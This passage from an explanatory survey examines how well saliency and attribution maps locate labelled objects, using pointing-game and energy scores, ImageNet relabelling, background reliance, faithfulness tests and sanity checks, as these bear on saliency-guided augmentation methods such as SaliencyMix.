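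Choe and colleagues attribute the earlier gains partly to the threshold. Many papers used a fixed value, often 20% of the map's maximum. CAM's map of a duck peaks sharply on the face, so its box can be too small at that threshold. A method that spreads the map over the body gets a bigger box, but most of this advantage disappears once each method uses its own best threshold. The earlier papers also used different training settings and different amounts of position information to tune their methods, and some tuned on the test images. Choe and colleagues tried 30 random combinations of settings for each method and used the same separate set of annotated images to choose among them.

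For ImageNet, the network in the last row of the table learned from boxes on only 10 images per class, and it located objects better than CAM did with labels for the whole training set. Choe and colleagues found that it overtook CAM at 8 to 10 annotated images per class. A training method that needs object positions might therefore do better with boxes for 10,000 images than with an attribution map for every image.

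### Ducks, feet and water

Choe and colleagues also show that the task can be impossible with image labels alone. Suppose a classifier has learned exactly how likely "duck" is, given each kind of image patch. Ducks' feet are often out of sight, while water appears in most duck photographs, so the probabilities might be:

| Patch | Probability of "duck" |
| --- | --- |
| Head | 0.95 |
| Water | 0.60 |
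| Feet | 0.40 |

No threshold separates the duck from the background. At 0.5, the program keeps the water but leaves out the feet, and at 0.7 it keeps only the head. Choe and colleagues prove that a perfect threshold exists only if every part of the object is at least as strongly associated with the label as every part of the background.

The condition for the saliency peak is easier to meet, because only the object's most salient part has to be more salient than the background. In this example the peak is on the duck's head, which is good enough for SaliencyMix. If the head is under water, the peak moves to the water.

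The ImageNet centre baseline also implies a minimum pointing-game score for always choosing the centre of the image. If a centred box and an annotated box have an IoU of at least 0.5, their overlap covers at least half of the centred box. The overlap must then span at least half of that box's width and half of its height, so it contains the centre of the image. The centre therefore lies inside an annotated box in at least 52.5% of these images. The true share is probably higher, since an object that fills the frame also covers the centre but may have a low IoU with the centred box.

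Choe and colleagues later revised their test to average over IoU thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and to drop the assumption that the object is the largest connected piece. They also recommend testing the network at the end of training, because localisation fluctuates a lot in the early epochs and the best score during training is partly luck.

### Ties and coarse maps

The pointing game needs a rule for maps where several pixels tie for the highest value, and the choice of rule can change which method scores highest. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares attribution methods on 565 ImageNet photographs from 50 classes, using object outlines from the ImageNet-S dataset and no 15-pixel margin. Under the paper's main rule, a tie counts as a hit if any of the tied pixels lies on the object.

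This rule favours LIME and KernelSHAP. Both divide the picture into about 80 superpixels (connected groups of similar pixels) and hide different combinations of them to estimate how much each contributes to the class score. All pixels in a superpixel get the same value, so the peak is typically a region of about 1,000 pixels. That region counts as a hit even if it is mostly meadow, as long as it touches the ox's hoof.

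The paper therefore scores the maps in two other ways. One picks one of the tied pixels at random, and the other averages every map over 16 × 16-pixel cells before finding the peak. The table shows some of the results for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. LRP-γ is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that gives extra weight to positive contributions, and TIBAV is an attention-based method for transformers.

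| Map | Any tied pixel | One tied pixel at random | 16-pixel cells |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KernelSHAP | 96.1% | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| LIME | 89.7% | 69.3% | 78.6% |
| TIBAV | 87.8% | 78.4% | 87.8% |
| LRP-γ | 87.3% | 87.3% | 96.8% |
| SmoothGrad | 70.6% | 70.6% | 83.5% |
| Input gradient | 36.1% | 36.1% | 38.2% |

LRP-γ moves from fourth place to first when the test uses a single pixel. That column is the relevant one for SaliencyMix, which needs one point. When several pixels tie for the maximum, software usually returns the first in reading order. In a superpixel map, that pixel lies on the top edge of the highest-scoring region, so a program using such a map would do better to take the middle of the region.

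The scoring in the last column is also lenient, because a cell evidently still counts as a hit if any part of it touches the object. TIBAV's map already consists of 16-pixel cells, so averaging leaves it unchanged, and its score is again 87.8%. LRP-γ's rise to 96.8% must come partly from this larger target and partly from the averaging, which removes isolated noisy pixels.

The input gradient's peak falls on the labelled object less often on newer networks, with a rate of 73.8% on VGG-16, 55.6% on ResNet-50 and 36.1% on ViT-B/16. The paper doesn't compare these rates with always choosing the centre of the image. However, the centre lies in a labelled box in at least 52.5% of Choe and colleagues' ImageNet images, so the gradient on ViT-B/16 is probably less accurate than always choosing the centre. Grad-CAM, which the paper tests only on the two convolutional networks, scores 83.0% on VGG-16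 and 87.3% on ResNet-50.

The test also drops the sign of each value before finding the peak, so for a method that gives both positive and negative values, the peak can be the strongest evidence against the ox.

All of these scores are lower on a second dataset, PASCAL VOC 2012. With the same transformer, LRP-γ falls from 87.3% to 59.1% and KernelSHAP from 96.1% to 79.3%. The drop may have more than one cause, because the network had learned ImageNet's classes, so the test used the nearest equivalent, such as "sorrel" for a horse, and VOC pictures often contain objects of several classes. Still, the hit rate on one set of photographs can greatly overstate the hit rate on another.

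### Measures that use the whole map

SAGE and Puzzle Mix use the value at every location, so the peak tells us little about how well a map would serve them. Energy-based measures add up the map instead. With a(i) for the size of the map's value at pixel i, and m(i) equal to 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, the share of the energy on the object is

E = Σ a(i) · m(i) / Σ a(i)

A completely flat map scores the object's share of the picture, which makes a natural baseline.

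Energy and peak can disagree. Suppose an ox fills 20% of the picture with a value of 0.5, a barn window fills 1% with a value of 1, and the remaining 79% has a value of 0.1. The peak is on the window, so the pointing game counts a miss. The energy on the ox is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01 + 0.079) = 53%

compared with 20% for a flat map. SaliencyMix would cut out the window, while SAGE would still show mostly ox in the blend.

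The same thing happens with real maps. On ViT-B/16, KernelSHAP has the highest pointing score, 96.1%, but puts only 56.5% of its energy on the object. *Playing the Network Backward* proposes a routing-game method, which treats the backward pass as a game between two players. Its pointing score is lower, at 82.5%, but it puts 71.1% of its energy on the object. A third measure, the share of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels that lie on the object, is more relevant to Attentive CutMix, which copies the highest-scoring cells. On that measure, KernelSHAP scores 82.3% and the routing game 78.8%.

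The routing game's pointing score varies between 62.8% and 83.0% depending on just one of its settings, which controls how strongly the calculation concentrates on the dominant paths through the network. The experimenters chose each method's settings using 50 images with outlines. This is a fair way to compare methods, but it uses the kind of position annotation that a saliency map is supposed to make unnecessary.

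### An edge map that wins the pointing game

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, ran the pointing game on a different task, finding the part of a photograph that an AI tool has edited. They trained a detector to recognise AI-generated pictures and checked whether saliency maps of its score locate the edited region. Their test set has 200 photographs in which an AI tool inserted an object or repainted a region, and the target is the region that the tool was asked to change.

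They also included maps that never use the detector. One is a blob in the middle, and another marks the edges in the picture.

| Map | Peak inside the edited region |
| --- | --- |
| Edge map | 65.0% |
| Occlusion | 60.5% |
| Centre baseline | 56.0% |
| Attention | 47.5% |
| SmoothGrad | 30.0% |
| Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM) | 20.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 17.0% |

The edge map beat every other method that produced a usable map for all 200 photographs. RISE scored higher, at 80.0%, but on only five photographs. The edge map's lead over occlusion, 130 hits to 121, could easily be chance, but its lead over most of the other attribution maps is too large to be easily explained by chance.

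This doesn't mean that an edge map would beat Grad-CAM at finding an ox. Kuturin and colleagues built the detector for fully generated pictures, and it flagged only 75 of the 200 edited ones, so most of the maps explain a decision that the photograph was real. The targets are also imprecise, since the median share of changed pixels outside the requested region was 17.5% in the full set of 368 edits. An inserted object also tends to be near the middle and have a clear outline, which favours both simple maps. Kuturin and colleagues attribute the result to the dataset, not the methods.

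They also measured faithfulness, which is how well a map identifies the regions that affect the model's output. They blurred the highest-scoring regions one after another and recorded how far the detector's score fell. Occlusion did clearly better than a random map, but the edge map's advantage was small enough to be due to chance. The edge map was therefore good at finding the edits but showed little about what the detector relied on. This may be acceptable for a training method, which needs the object's position and not an explanation of the classifier.

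The energy measure again gives a different order. Occlusion puts 28.7% of its energy in the edited region, compared with 25.2% for the edge map, 21.6% for the centre baseline and 16.8% for a random map. Kuturin and colleagues, following Choe and colleagues, require a map to beat the best simple map, not just a random one. Without that rule, SmoothGrad's peak hit rate of 30.0% would look like a success compared with the random map's 7.5%.

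### A peak without the class

The hit rates from the VOC, COCO and ImageNet tests don't apply to SaliencyMix's detector, because every attribution map in those tests was computed using the correct class, which the detector is never given.

Comparing guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM gives a rough idea of how much it helps for a map to depend on the class, because guided backpropagation's maps hardly change with the class. On COCO, guided backpropagation scores 39.1% and Grad-CAM 54.2%. On the difficult part of VOC, where every picture contains at least two classes, the scores are 53.0% and 74.0%. But the two methods also differ in other ways. Zhang and colleagues' subtraction of the "not an elephant" map is a cleaner comparison, since the network and the rest of the calculation stay the same. With GoogLeNet, the subtraction helped more when pictures contained several classes, raising the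 score by 11.9 points on the difficult part of VOC, compared with 5.8 points on all of VOC.

Like SaliencyMix's detector, the edge map uses only the image, so it is a closer match to that detector than any attribution map is. It scored 65.0%, so such a map can find a marked region fairly often, but the marked regions were AI edits, not labelled objects.

A direct test would be to run the detector on ImageNet's validation images, count how often the saliency peak lies inside a box for the labelled class, and compare that with how often the centre of the image does. The centre does at least 52.5% of the time, so a detector with a hit rate of 50% would be less reliable than always choosing the centre.

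### How much label weight a miss can misplace

Suppose the saliency peak lies on the labelled object with probability h. SaliencyMix always includes the peak in its patch, so whenever the peak hits, the patch contains at least some of the object. The patch can miss the object completely only when the peak misses, which happens with probability 1 − h. In that case the whole source weight r is misplaced. On average, then,

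label weight misplaced by missing the object ≤ r · (1 − h)

For r = 0.2, this is at most 0.06 if h is 0.7, and at most 0.02 if h is 0.9.

The real figure is lower, because a patch can contain part of the object even when the peak falls outside it. At r = 0.2, the patch normally extends 50 pixels from the peak in each direction. If the peak is on a barn 30 pixels to the left of the ox, the patch still includes a strip of ox up to 20 pixels wide. Three quarters of all draws of r are above 0.25, which makes the patch at least half as wide and half as high as the image. Because SaliencyMix keeps the patch inside the frame, a patch that large always covers the middle of the image and includes part of any object there, wherever the peak is.

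A random patch also misplaces little weight in this way. In the 13.3% of CutMix pictures where Nauen and colleagues found no source object, the source label has an average weight of 15.3%, which comes to 0.02 when averaged over all mixed pictures. For SaliencyMix, the bound averaged over all values of r is (1 − h)/2, which is 0.15 for h = 0.7 and 0.05 for h = 0.9. The hit rate would have to exceed 96% before the bound alone guaranteed an improvement on random patches. A hit rate of 70% or even 90% therefore doesn't prove that SaliencyMix does better than random, though it may well do so, because the bound ignores misses where the patch still contains part of the object.

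The same figures show that a more accurate peak would have a limited benefit. A peak that always hit the object would remove those 2 percentage points, but the average gap between CutMix's label weights and the visible share of each object is 21.5 points. Most of that gap comes from pictures in which both objects are visible but the label gives them the wrong weights, which a more accurate peak would not change.

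## When the most salient region is not the labelled object

A saliency map can be correct and still lead a training method to the wrong region. A visual saliency detector may find the most conspicuous thing in a photograph when the label refers to something else. An attribution map may correctly show that a classifier recognises oxen by the grass. Even when the map peaks on the ox, the peak may mark only its head, so a small patch around it leaves out the rest of the animal.

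### Several objects but one label

ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, though many show several things. To find out how many, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, re-annotated all 50,000 validation images and released the result in August 2026 as ReImageNet. They trained seven annotators, who worked through the 1,000 classes in 97 groups of related classes. Before labelling a class, an annotator looked through its photographs and wrote down what they actually show. The annotators then drew boxes around the objects that stand out at first glance, and could use suggestions from an object detector and an image-text model. The team had originally planned to label every visible object, but dropped the plan because the labels depended on how hard each annotator searched for things a few dozen pixels wide.

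The new labels divide the validation set as follows.

| New labels | Images | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One label, which matches the original | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| One label, which differs from the original | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several labels, including the original | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Several labels, without the original | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No ImageNet class in the picture | 1,886 | 3.8% |

Several labels apply to 33.3% of the images. The original label is wrong for about 12% of all the images, including the 3.8% that have no ImageNet class.

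When the label is wrong, the object it names isn't in the image, but the map still has a peak. One photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. A Grad-CAM map for "pier" would probably mark whichever part looks most like a pier. Other errors affect the map less. A photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, a snake that looks almost the same, so the peak could still be on the snake.

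The 33.3% slightly overstates how often a picture shows several objects, because one object can have two labels, such as "wall clock" and "analogue clock". But 15,754 images (31.5%) have at least two boxes with different labels. Earlier relabelling projects found several labels in only 11.0% to 21.6% of images. Volkov and colleagues attribute the difference to their originally exhaustive approach, so some of the extra objects may be too small to attract the saliency peak. Their results cover only the validation set, whereas a training method uses the training set, which has a somewhat different mix of images.

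A second object is not a problem if the label names the more prominent one. But according to Volkov and colleagues, the label typically reflects the search query that retrieved the photograph and often doesn't name the dominant object. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) likewise calls the label in such cases one of many equally valid descriptions.

For *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), annotators chose a label for each distinct object in 10,000 validation images and picked the main object in each image. In 650 of the 2,156 images with several objects, most annotators picked a main object other than the one the dataset's label names. A detector that perfectly reproduced their choices would pick the wrong object in at least 6.5% of all the images. In one typical case, the label names a pickelhaube, a spiked helmet, but the military uniform is more prominent.

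An attribution map for "pickelhaube" has an advantage here because it uses the label. But classifiers predict the labels of these photographs much better than choosing one of the objects at random would. The paper suggests that they use a pattern in the dataset, in which uniforms often appear in photographs labelled "pickelhaube" but helmets appear less often in those labelled "military uniform". Such a classifier may use the uniform as evidence for the helmet, and its map may then peak on the uniform.

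The advantage also disappears if the map explains the classifier's predicted class instead of the label, because the two can refer to different objects. In the ReImageNet pictures with several labels, the predictions of ten models matched the largest object in only 50% to 59% of cases, and the second largest in 26% to 33%.

### Classifiers that rely on the background

Even if the ox is the only object, a classifier may recognise it partly by the meadow. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues built the ImageNet-9 dataset to measure this in *Noise or Signal* (2020). It groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, and separates each object from its background. Networks trained only on pictures with the object removed classified 40% to 50% of test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

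This proves that backgrounds contain information about the class, but not that ordinary networks use it. To test whether they do, Xiao and colleagues pasted each object onto a background from another picture of the same class or from a picture of a random class. A 50-layer network trained on ImageNet scored 82.3% with matching backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones. Across the ImageNet networks they tested, the gap ranged from 6.0 to 13.6 points. Networks trained on the nine classes alone classified about 35% of the pictures correctly in their original form but incorrectly with the object on a random background. That figure probably overstates how much the networks depend on backgrounds, since some cut-outs were imperfect and some of the new backgrounds were misleading.

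With 1,000 classes, networks can seldom identify the right one from the background alone. Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, covered the object in ImageNet photographs with a white patch and tested 32 networks. An 18-layer network named the right class in 0.89% of cases and the most accurate network in 5.88%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The more accurate networks made better use of the background, but they also performed better when a white or textured background replaced it. For a typical class, the background probably adds to the evidence from the object without outweighing it, so the saliency map can still peak on the object.

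For some classes, the background outweighs the object. In *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi collected outlines for 15 classes in which a trained network's five most important features were all something other than the object. These features included the dogs for dog sleds and the other keys for space bars. They retrained the last layer of two ImageNet networks on these classes and then removed the objects from the test images.

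| Test images | ResNet-50 | Small vision transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 94.25% | 96.79% |
| Object greyed out | 75.94% | 84.22% |
| Whole box around the object greyed out | 69.39% | 80.48% |
| Box filled with neighbouring background | 67.38% | 81.15% |

Random guessing among 15 classes would give 6.7% accuracy. The grey silhouette of a sled may still reveal the class, but accuracy hardly drops further in the last two rows, where the shape is gone too. Noise in the background also lowered accuracy more than noise on the object did.

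Moayeri and colleagues kept the part of each Grad-CAM map above half of its maximum and compared it with the object's outline. The average IoU for the ResNet-50 was 18.44%. The score is low partly because the maps are coarse. A blob centred on a hockey puck would still be much larger than the puck. But several of the maps they show clearly highlight the wrong thing, such as the gymnast instead of the horizontal bar. Given such a map, SaliencyMix would paste the gymnast's leg into another image and add "horizontal bar" to that image's label.

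These 15 classes are extreme cases, but the problem occurs in weaker forms elsewhere in ImageNet. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) tested how much a ResNet-50 relied on particular features by adding a little noise to the regions where they appear. Accuracy fell by 41.54% for band-aids when the noise was added to fingers, by 32.31% for plates when it was added to food, and by 21.54% for butterflies when it was added to flowers. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) used real photographs that show the associated feature without the object, and found that such features heavily influenced every network trained only on the standard ImageNet set.

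### Small objects

The background matters more when the object is small. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled the holes with generated background and pasted the objects back at different sizes. These are the results for a ResNet-50 with the object in the middle of a 224-pixel image.

| Width of the object | Own background | Random background |
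| --- | --- | --- |
| 112 pixels | 65.87% | 46.58% |
| 84 pixels | 56.46% | 28.44% |
| 56 pixels | 38.62% | 8.71% |

With a random background, the network loses about three tenths of its accuracy at 112 pixels and more than three quarters at 56 pixels. Shrinking an object also removes detail, which lowers accuracy in both columns, but the background causes the growing gap between them.

Small objects are a problem for saliency guidance. Random CutMix patches miss or hide them most often, and a classifier's saliency map could prevent some of those failures. But these are also the images in which the surroundings are most useful to the classifier, so its map may highlight them instead of the object. A visual saliency detector avoids this problem because it has not learned to associate meadows with oxen, although it may still highlight another unlabelled region, such as a road sign.

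### One distinctive part

When the classifier does rely on the object, it may need only one distinctive part, such as a duck's head. *MinMaxCAM* (Wang, Oramasr and Tuytelaars, 2021) found this pattern in CAM maps from VGG16. Maps from ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, two other convolutional networks, tended instead to spill over into the background, sometimes across the whole image, when the researchers modified the networks to give a finer grid.

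For cut-and-paste training, a peak on the head is a hit, but it affects which parts of the animal the patches show. Suppose an ox stands sideways in a 224-pixel picture, with its nose 30 pixels from the left edge, its tail at 190 pixels and the saliency peak on its head at 50. Because SaliencyMix keeps its patch inside the frame, the patch reaches the tail only if it is at least 190 pixels wide, which requires

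r ≥ (190 / 224)² = 0.72

Since r is uniform between 0 and 1, 72% of the patches from this picture leave out the tail, and the smallest show only the head. If most ox pictures are like this, the model trains on many patches labelled "ox" that show only the head and few that show only the hindquarters. It may then do worse on an ox with its head behind a tree, which is the kind of picture Cutout was meant to prepare it for.

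Wang and colleagues tried to correct both faults by adjusting only the network's last layer. They multiply each image by its own map and compute the network's features for the masked image. One penalty makes these features similar across images of the same class, which shrinks the map towards what the images have in common. A second penalty makes them similar to the features of the unmasked image, which stretches the map over more of the object. On ImageNet, this raised the share of correct boxes from 61.1% to 64.6% with VGG16 and from 64.2% to 66.7% with ResNet-50.

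The first penalty relies on images of a class having different backgrounds. If nearly every ox stands in a meadow, the images also share the meadow, and the penalty does not train the network to remove it from the map. The method can therefore extend a map from the head to the body, but it can't be expected to fix a classifier that recognises oxen by the grass.

### Accurate brain-scan classifiers with few hits

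Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (October 2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, found a large gap between accuracy and hit rate in medical images. They used 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients, each showing one of three tumour types, with the tumour outlined by radiologists. They trained a ResNet-50 to classify the tumour type, kept all of a patient's scans in the same data split, and tested the model's Grad-CAM maps with the pointing game.

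For pituitary tumours, the network was right in 94.87% of cases, but the saliency peak lay on the tumour in only 7.13%, and only 3.21% of the map's energy was on the tumour. These tumours can be small, and there is no centre baseline to compare with, so the hit rate alone doesn't prove that the network ignores them. But there is independent evidence that it could. *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset* reports high accuracy in classifying tumour type without any information about the tumour, and suggests that the choice of slice reveals the type, because radiologists selected each two-dimensional slice from a full scan. A slice through the pituitary gland shows characteristic anatomy around the gland, whatever the tumour looks like.

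Akter and colleagues then trained a second network to produce more consistent maps. If the program flips an image, its map should flip too. Let a_i be the map of image i after the program has transformed the map, and b_i the map of the transformed image. The extra penalty for image i is

L_i = −log [ exp(sim(a_i, b_i) / 0.5) / Σ_j exp(sim(a_i, b_j) / 0.5) ]

where sim measures how alike two maps are and the sum runs over all images in the batch. The penalty is small when the two maps of an image resemble each other more than they resemble the maps of other images. It uses no tumour outlines, so a map that consistently highlights the wrong tissue can satisfy it.

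| Measure | Ordinary training | With the consistency penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Peak on the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Energy on the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region removal (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The last three rows measure faithfulness. Insertion starts from a blank image, restores the highest-scoring pixels first and tracks the probability of the class. Deletion removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so the probability should fall quickly. Region removal does the same with whole regions. The new maps agree better with the tumour outlines, but one faithfulness score improved, one got worse and one didn't change. The hit rate for pituitary tumours rose only to 12.67%, while accuracy was still above 94%.

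The pituitary scores also show how hard faithfulness is to measure. Under ordinary training, pituitary tumours had the best deletion score of the three tumour types (0.07) and the worst insertion score (0.43). Removing the highlighted pixels made the predicted probability collapse almost at once, although very few of those pixels were on the tumour. This could mean that the network relies on other tissue, or that any damage to a scan lowers the probability it assigns to a pituitary tumour. The meningioma scores give some support to the second explanation. The probability of meningioma stayed high during both tests (0.96 for insertion and 0.69 for deletion), as if the network defaulted to that label for damaged scans.

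The study used one dataset, one network design and one random seed, so the size of the effect may differ for photographs. It is still a clear example of better localisation without a consistent gain in faithfulness.

### Localisation against faithfulness

Choosing training patches requires a map that locates the labelled object, but such a map is faithful to the classifier only if the classifier relies on that object. If the classifier recognises dog sleds by the dogs, a faithful map peaks on the dogs rather than the sled. Making attribution maps more faithful therefore does not necessarily produce better training patches.

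A faithful map can even mark a region that contains no information about the class. Suppose haze of brightness g covers a whole picture, so the ox region has the value x₁ = o + g and the sky has x₂ = g, where o is the part that identifies the ox. The classifier can remove the haze by subtracting:

S = x₁ − x₂ = o

The input gradient is 1 for the ox and −1 for the sky, so a map of gradient magnitudes scores them equally. The sky affects the output, but its brightness alone is no evidence of whether there is an ox.

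Faithfulness doesn't always identify a single region either. Sagemüller and Verdier (2022), in *Ablation Path Saliency*, compared two ways of gradually replacing an image with a blurred version. The first keeps the predicted class for as long as possible, and the second destroys it as quickly as possible. The regions kept longest in the first were often not the ones removed first in the second, contrary to what they expected.

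A region can be enough for a classifier to recognise an object without being necessary, and vice versa. If a classifier can recognise an ox from either the head or the body, the head alone is enough, but the classifier still recognises the ox when the head is removed. If it needs both horns and hooves, it fails when the horns are removed and also when only the horns are kept. A cut-and-paste method needs a region that is enough by itself, because the patch is pasted into a new picture without its surroundings. A method that hides evidence needs a region whose removal stops the classifier from recognising the object. A map that scores well on deletion may therefore be a poor guide to what to paste.

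### When a model's own map selects its training images

Reliance on the background is more worrying when the map comes from the model being trained. Suppose a half-trained model recognises oxen mainly by meadows, and its map peaks on the meadow in 60% of the ox photographs. If the method cuts small patches around the peak, about 60% of them will show only grass but carry the label "ox", whereas random patches of the same size might do so 40% of the time. Training on these patches strengthens the model's association between grass and oxen, and the next maps may peak on grass even more often.

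Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) describe part of this risk in *MaskTune*. They argue that methods that use attention to mask out irrelevant regions during training can't be relied on to discard a misleading cue, because the attention may settle on that cue. The argument comes from their discussion of earlier work, not from an experiment, so it remains uncertain how strong the loop is in practice.

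The loop could also improve the maps. If the map peaks on the ox in most photographs, cut-and-paste training moves oxen into kitchens and streets, which weakens the link between oxen and meadows. Xiao and colleagues tested a related idea by training a network on objects with random backgrounds. It scored 17.3 points higher than an ordinarily trained network on test images with random backgrounds, but was less accurate on the original images. Its saliency maps also highlighted more of the object in the two examples they show. Those experiments used annotated boxes and a segmentation program to find the objects, so they don't show that a model can improve its maps unaided.

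How far an error can spread depends on where the saliency map comes from. SaliencyMix uses a fixed detector, so there is no feedback loop between the map and the model being trained. Attentive CutMix uses a separate pretrained network, which can pass its biases on to that model but doesn't acquire new ones from it. Puzzle Mix and SAGE compute their maps from the model being trained, so its errors could affect the images it trains on next.

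### Hiding the peak to break the habit

Like the versions of Cutout that hide the most salient squares, MaskTune hides what a network relies on so that the network learns other cues. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues first train a network normally. For each training image, they compute a variant of Grad-CAM for the most probable class and black out every location whose value exceeds the map's mean by more than two standard deviations. They then train for one more epoch on the masked images at a low learning rate. Higher rates or more epochs made the network forget useful features.

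One test used celebrity photographs, with hair colour as the label. Only 0.85% of the training pictures show blond men, so a network can do well by treating "man" as evidence for dark hair. A second test used birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and a third used ImageNet-9.

| Test | Before | After MaskTune |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hair colour, worst group | 47.2% | 78.0% |
| Hair colour, average | 95.6% | 91.3% |
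| Birds, worst group | 80.8% | 86.4% |
| Birds, average | 94.0% | 93.0% |
| ImageNet-9, matching background | 89.8% | 91.1% |
| ImageNet-9, random background | 75.6% | 78.6% |

The gain on hair colour is large, though average accuracy falls by 4.3 points. On ImageNet-9, which is closer to ordinary training images, the gap between matching and random backgrounds shrank only from 14.2 to 12.5 points. In another test, the researchers put a small blue square in the corner of nearly all the handwritten digits of one class and almost none of the other. Masking the peak worked much better there than masking a random area, so the map contributes something.

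The corner square is easy to mask because it is small and separate from the digit. A faint tint across the whole picture has no saliency peak to mask, and Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail in such cases. The method also hides whatever the network relies on, useful or not. If the network already recognises oxen by their heads, masking the heads may teach it to use their bodies as well. But a mask that covers the whole ox leaves the network only the meadow to learn from.

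## How maps change with the method, the layer, the input and the weights

Researchers have often found that attribution maps differ greatly when the picture, the network or the method changes. But most of their tests compare whole maps, and a map can change a lot while its peak stays in the same place.

Spearman's rank correlation is a common measure of how well two maps agree. It ranks all the pixels in each map and compares the two rankings, giving 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. If two maps of a 224 × 224 image have the same 1,000 top pixels in the same order, but the other 49,176 pixels are unrelated noise, the correlation is only about 0.06 even though the peaks coincide. Swapping the peak on the ox with a middling pixel on the barn in one of two identical maps moves that map's peak to the wrong object, but the correlation stays above 0.999.

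### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In another test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

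The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation and its product with Grad-CAM failed. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no network, and found that the maps from guided backpropagation and its variants resembled the edge detector's output most.

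With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the values became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the magnitudes still showed the outline of a bird after several more stages of randomization. The outline remained because both methods multiply gradients by the pixel's value or by its difference from a baseline. On handwritten digits, the black background therefore gets no attribution. The peak lies on the digit as long as any pixel gets a nonzero value, so a network that has learned nothing would get a perfect score in the pointing game.

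A map that fails these tests can therefore still locate objects. Guided backpropagation, for example, beat the centre baseline on PASCAL VOC. Passing doesn't prove much either, because a peak that moves from one patch of grass to another also counts as a change.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of pictures could explain the failures. If a picture shows one centred object and little else, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, and similar maps would be correct. In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which pictures the test uses. They propose comparing the maps across several tasks t:

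Λ(x) = Σ_t [ S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′) ] · Pr(t | x)

If the saliency map of a picture clearly differs between a network trained on a task and a random network, the map depends on the network.

They then designed tasks for which the correct map is known. In one, they placed two ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always named the object from one group of five classes, which included espresso. After fine-tuning, the network was right about 77% of the time. In the examples they show, the input gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted only the espresso. With a random network, or an ImageNet network before fine-tuning, both methods highlighted both pictures. Tasks built from handwritten digits gave similar results.

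This is good evidence that guided backpropagation can depend on the network, though it comes from example maps, not hit rates. But that doesn't make the method a good way to find the labelled object. The fine-tuned network had learned to ignore baboons altogether, whereas an ordinary ImageNet classifier has to recognise both baboons and espressos. The ImageNet network before fine-tuning is closer to what a training method would use, and its maps highlighted both objects.

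Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, randomised the weights of three object detectors and scored the resulting maps by eye. The scores depended more on the detector than on the saliency method. EfficientDet-D0 did best with every method, including guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation changes the gradient only at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the result is the same as the input gradient. The same should hold for standard vision transformers, which use a smoother function instead of the ReLU.

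This is weak evidence about the detectors because it rests on only 15 pictures and subjective scores, but one failure is informative. When Padmanabhan and colleagues randomised the detector Faster R-CNN, its guided backpropagation maps showed a checkerboard pattern. These maps scored as close to the originals on a similarity measure based on local patterns, although their centre of mass had moved.

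### Shifting every pixel value

A program can store black as 0 and white as 1, or black as −1 and white as 0. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, used this to build two networks that give the same output for every picture but receive different numbers. If m is the shift, they change the bias b of each first-layer unit with weights w to

b₂ = b₁ − w · m

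so that w · (x + m) + b₂ = w · x + b₁. Every later layer then receives exactly what it received before.

A linear model with two pixels shows what happens to the maps. Its score for "ox" is 2 · x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is a pixel on the ox and x₂ is a pixel on the barn. With x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.2, the score is 2.0. Subtracting 1 from both pixels gives −0.1 and −0.8. The bias changes from 0 to 0 − (−2 − 1) = 3 to compensate, so the score is still −0.2 − 0.8 + 3 = 2.0.

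| Pixel | Gradient, either coding | Gradient times input, black = 0 | Gradient times input, black = −1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ox | 2 | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| Barn | 1 | 0.2 | −0.8 |

The gradient peaks on the ox. If the program ranks pixels by magnitude, gradient times input peaks on the barn for the same picture and prediction.

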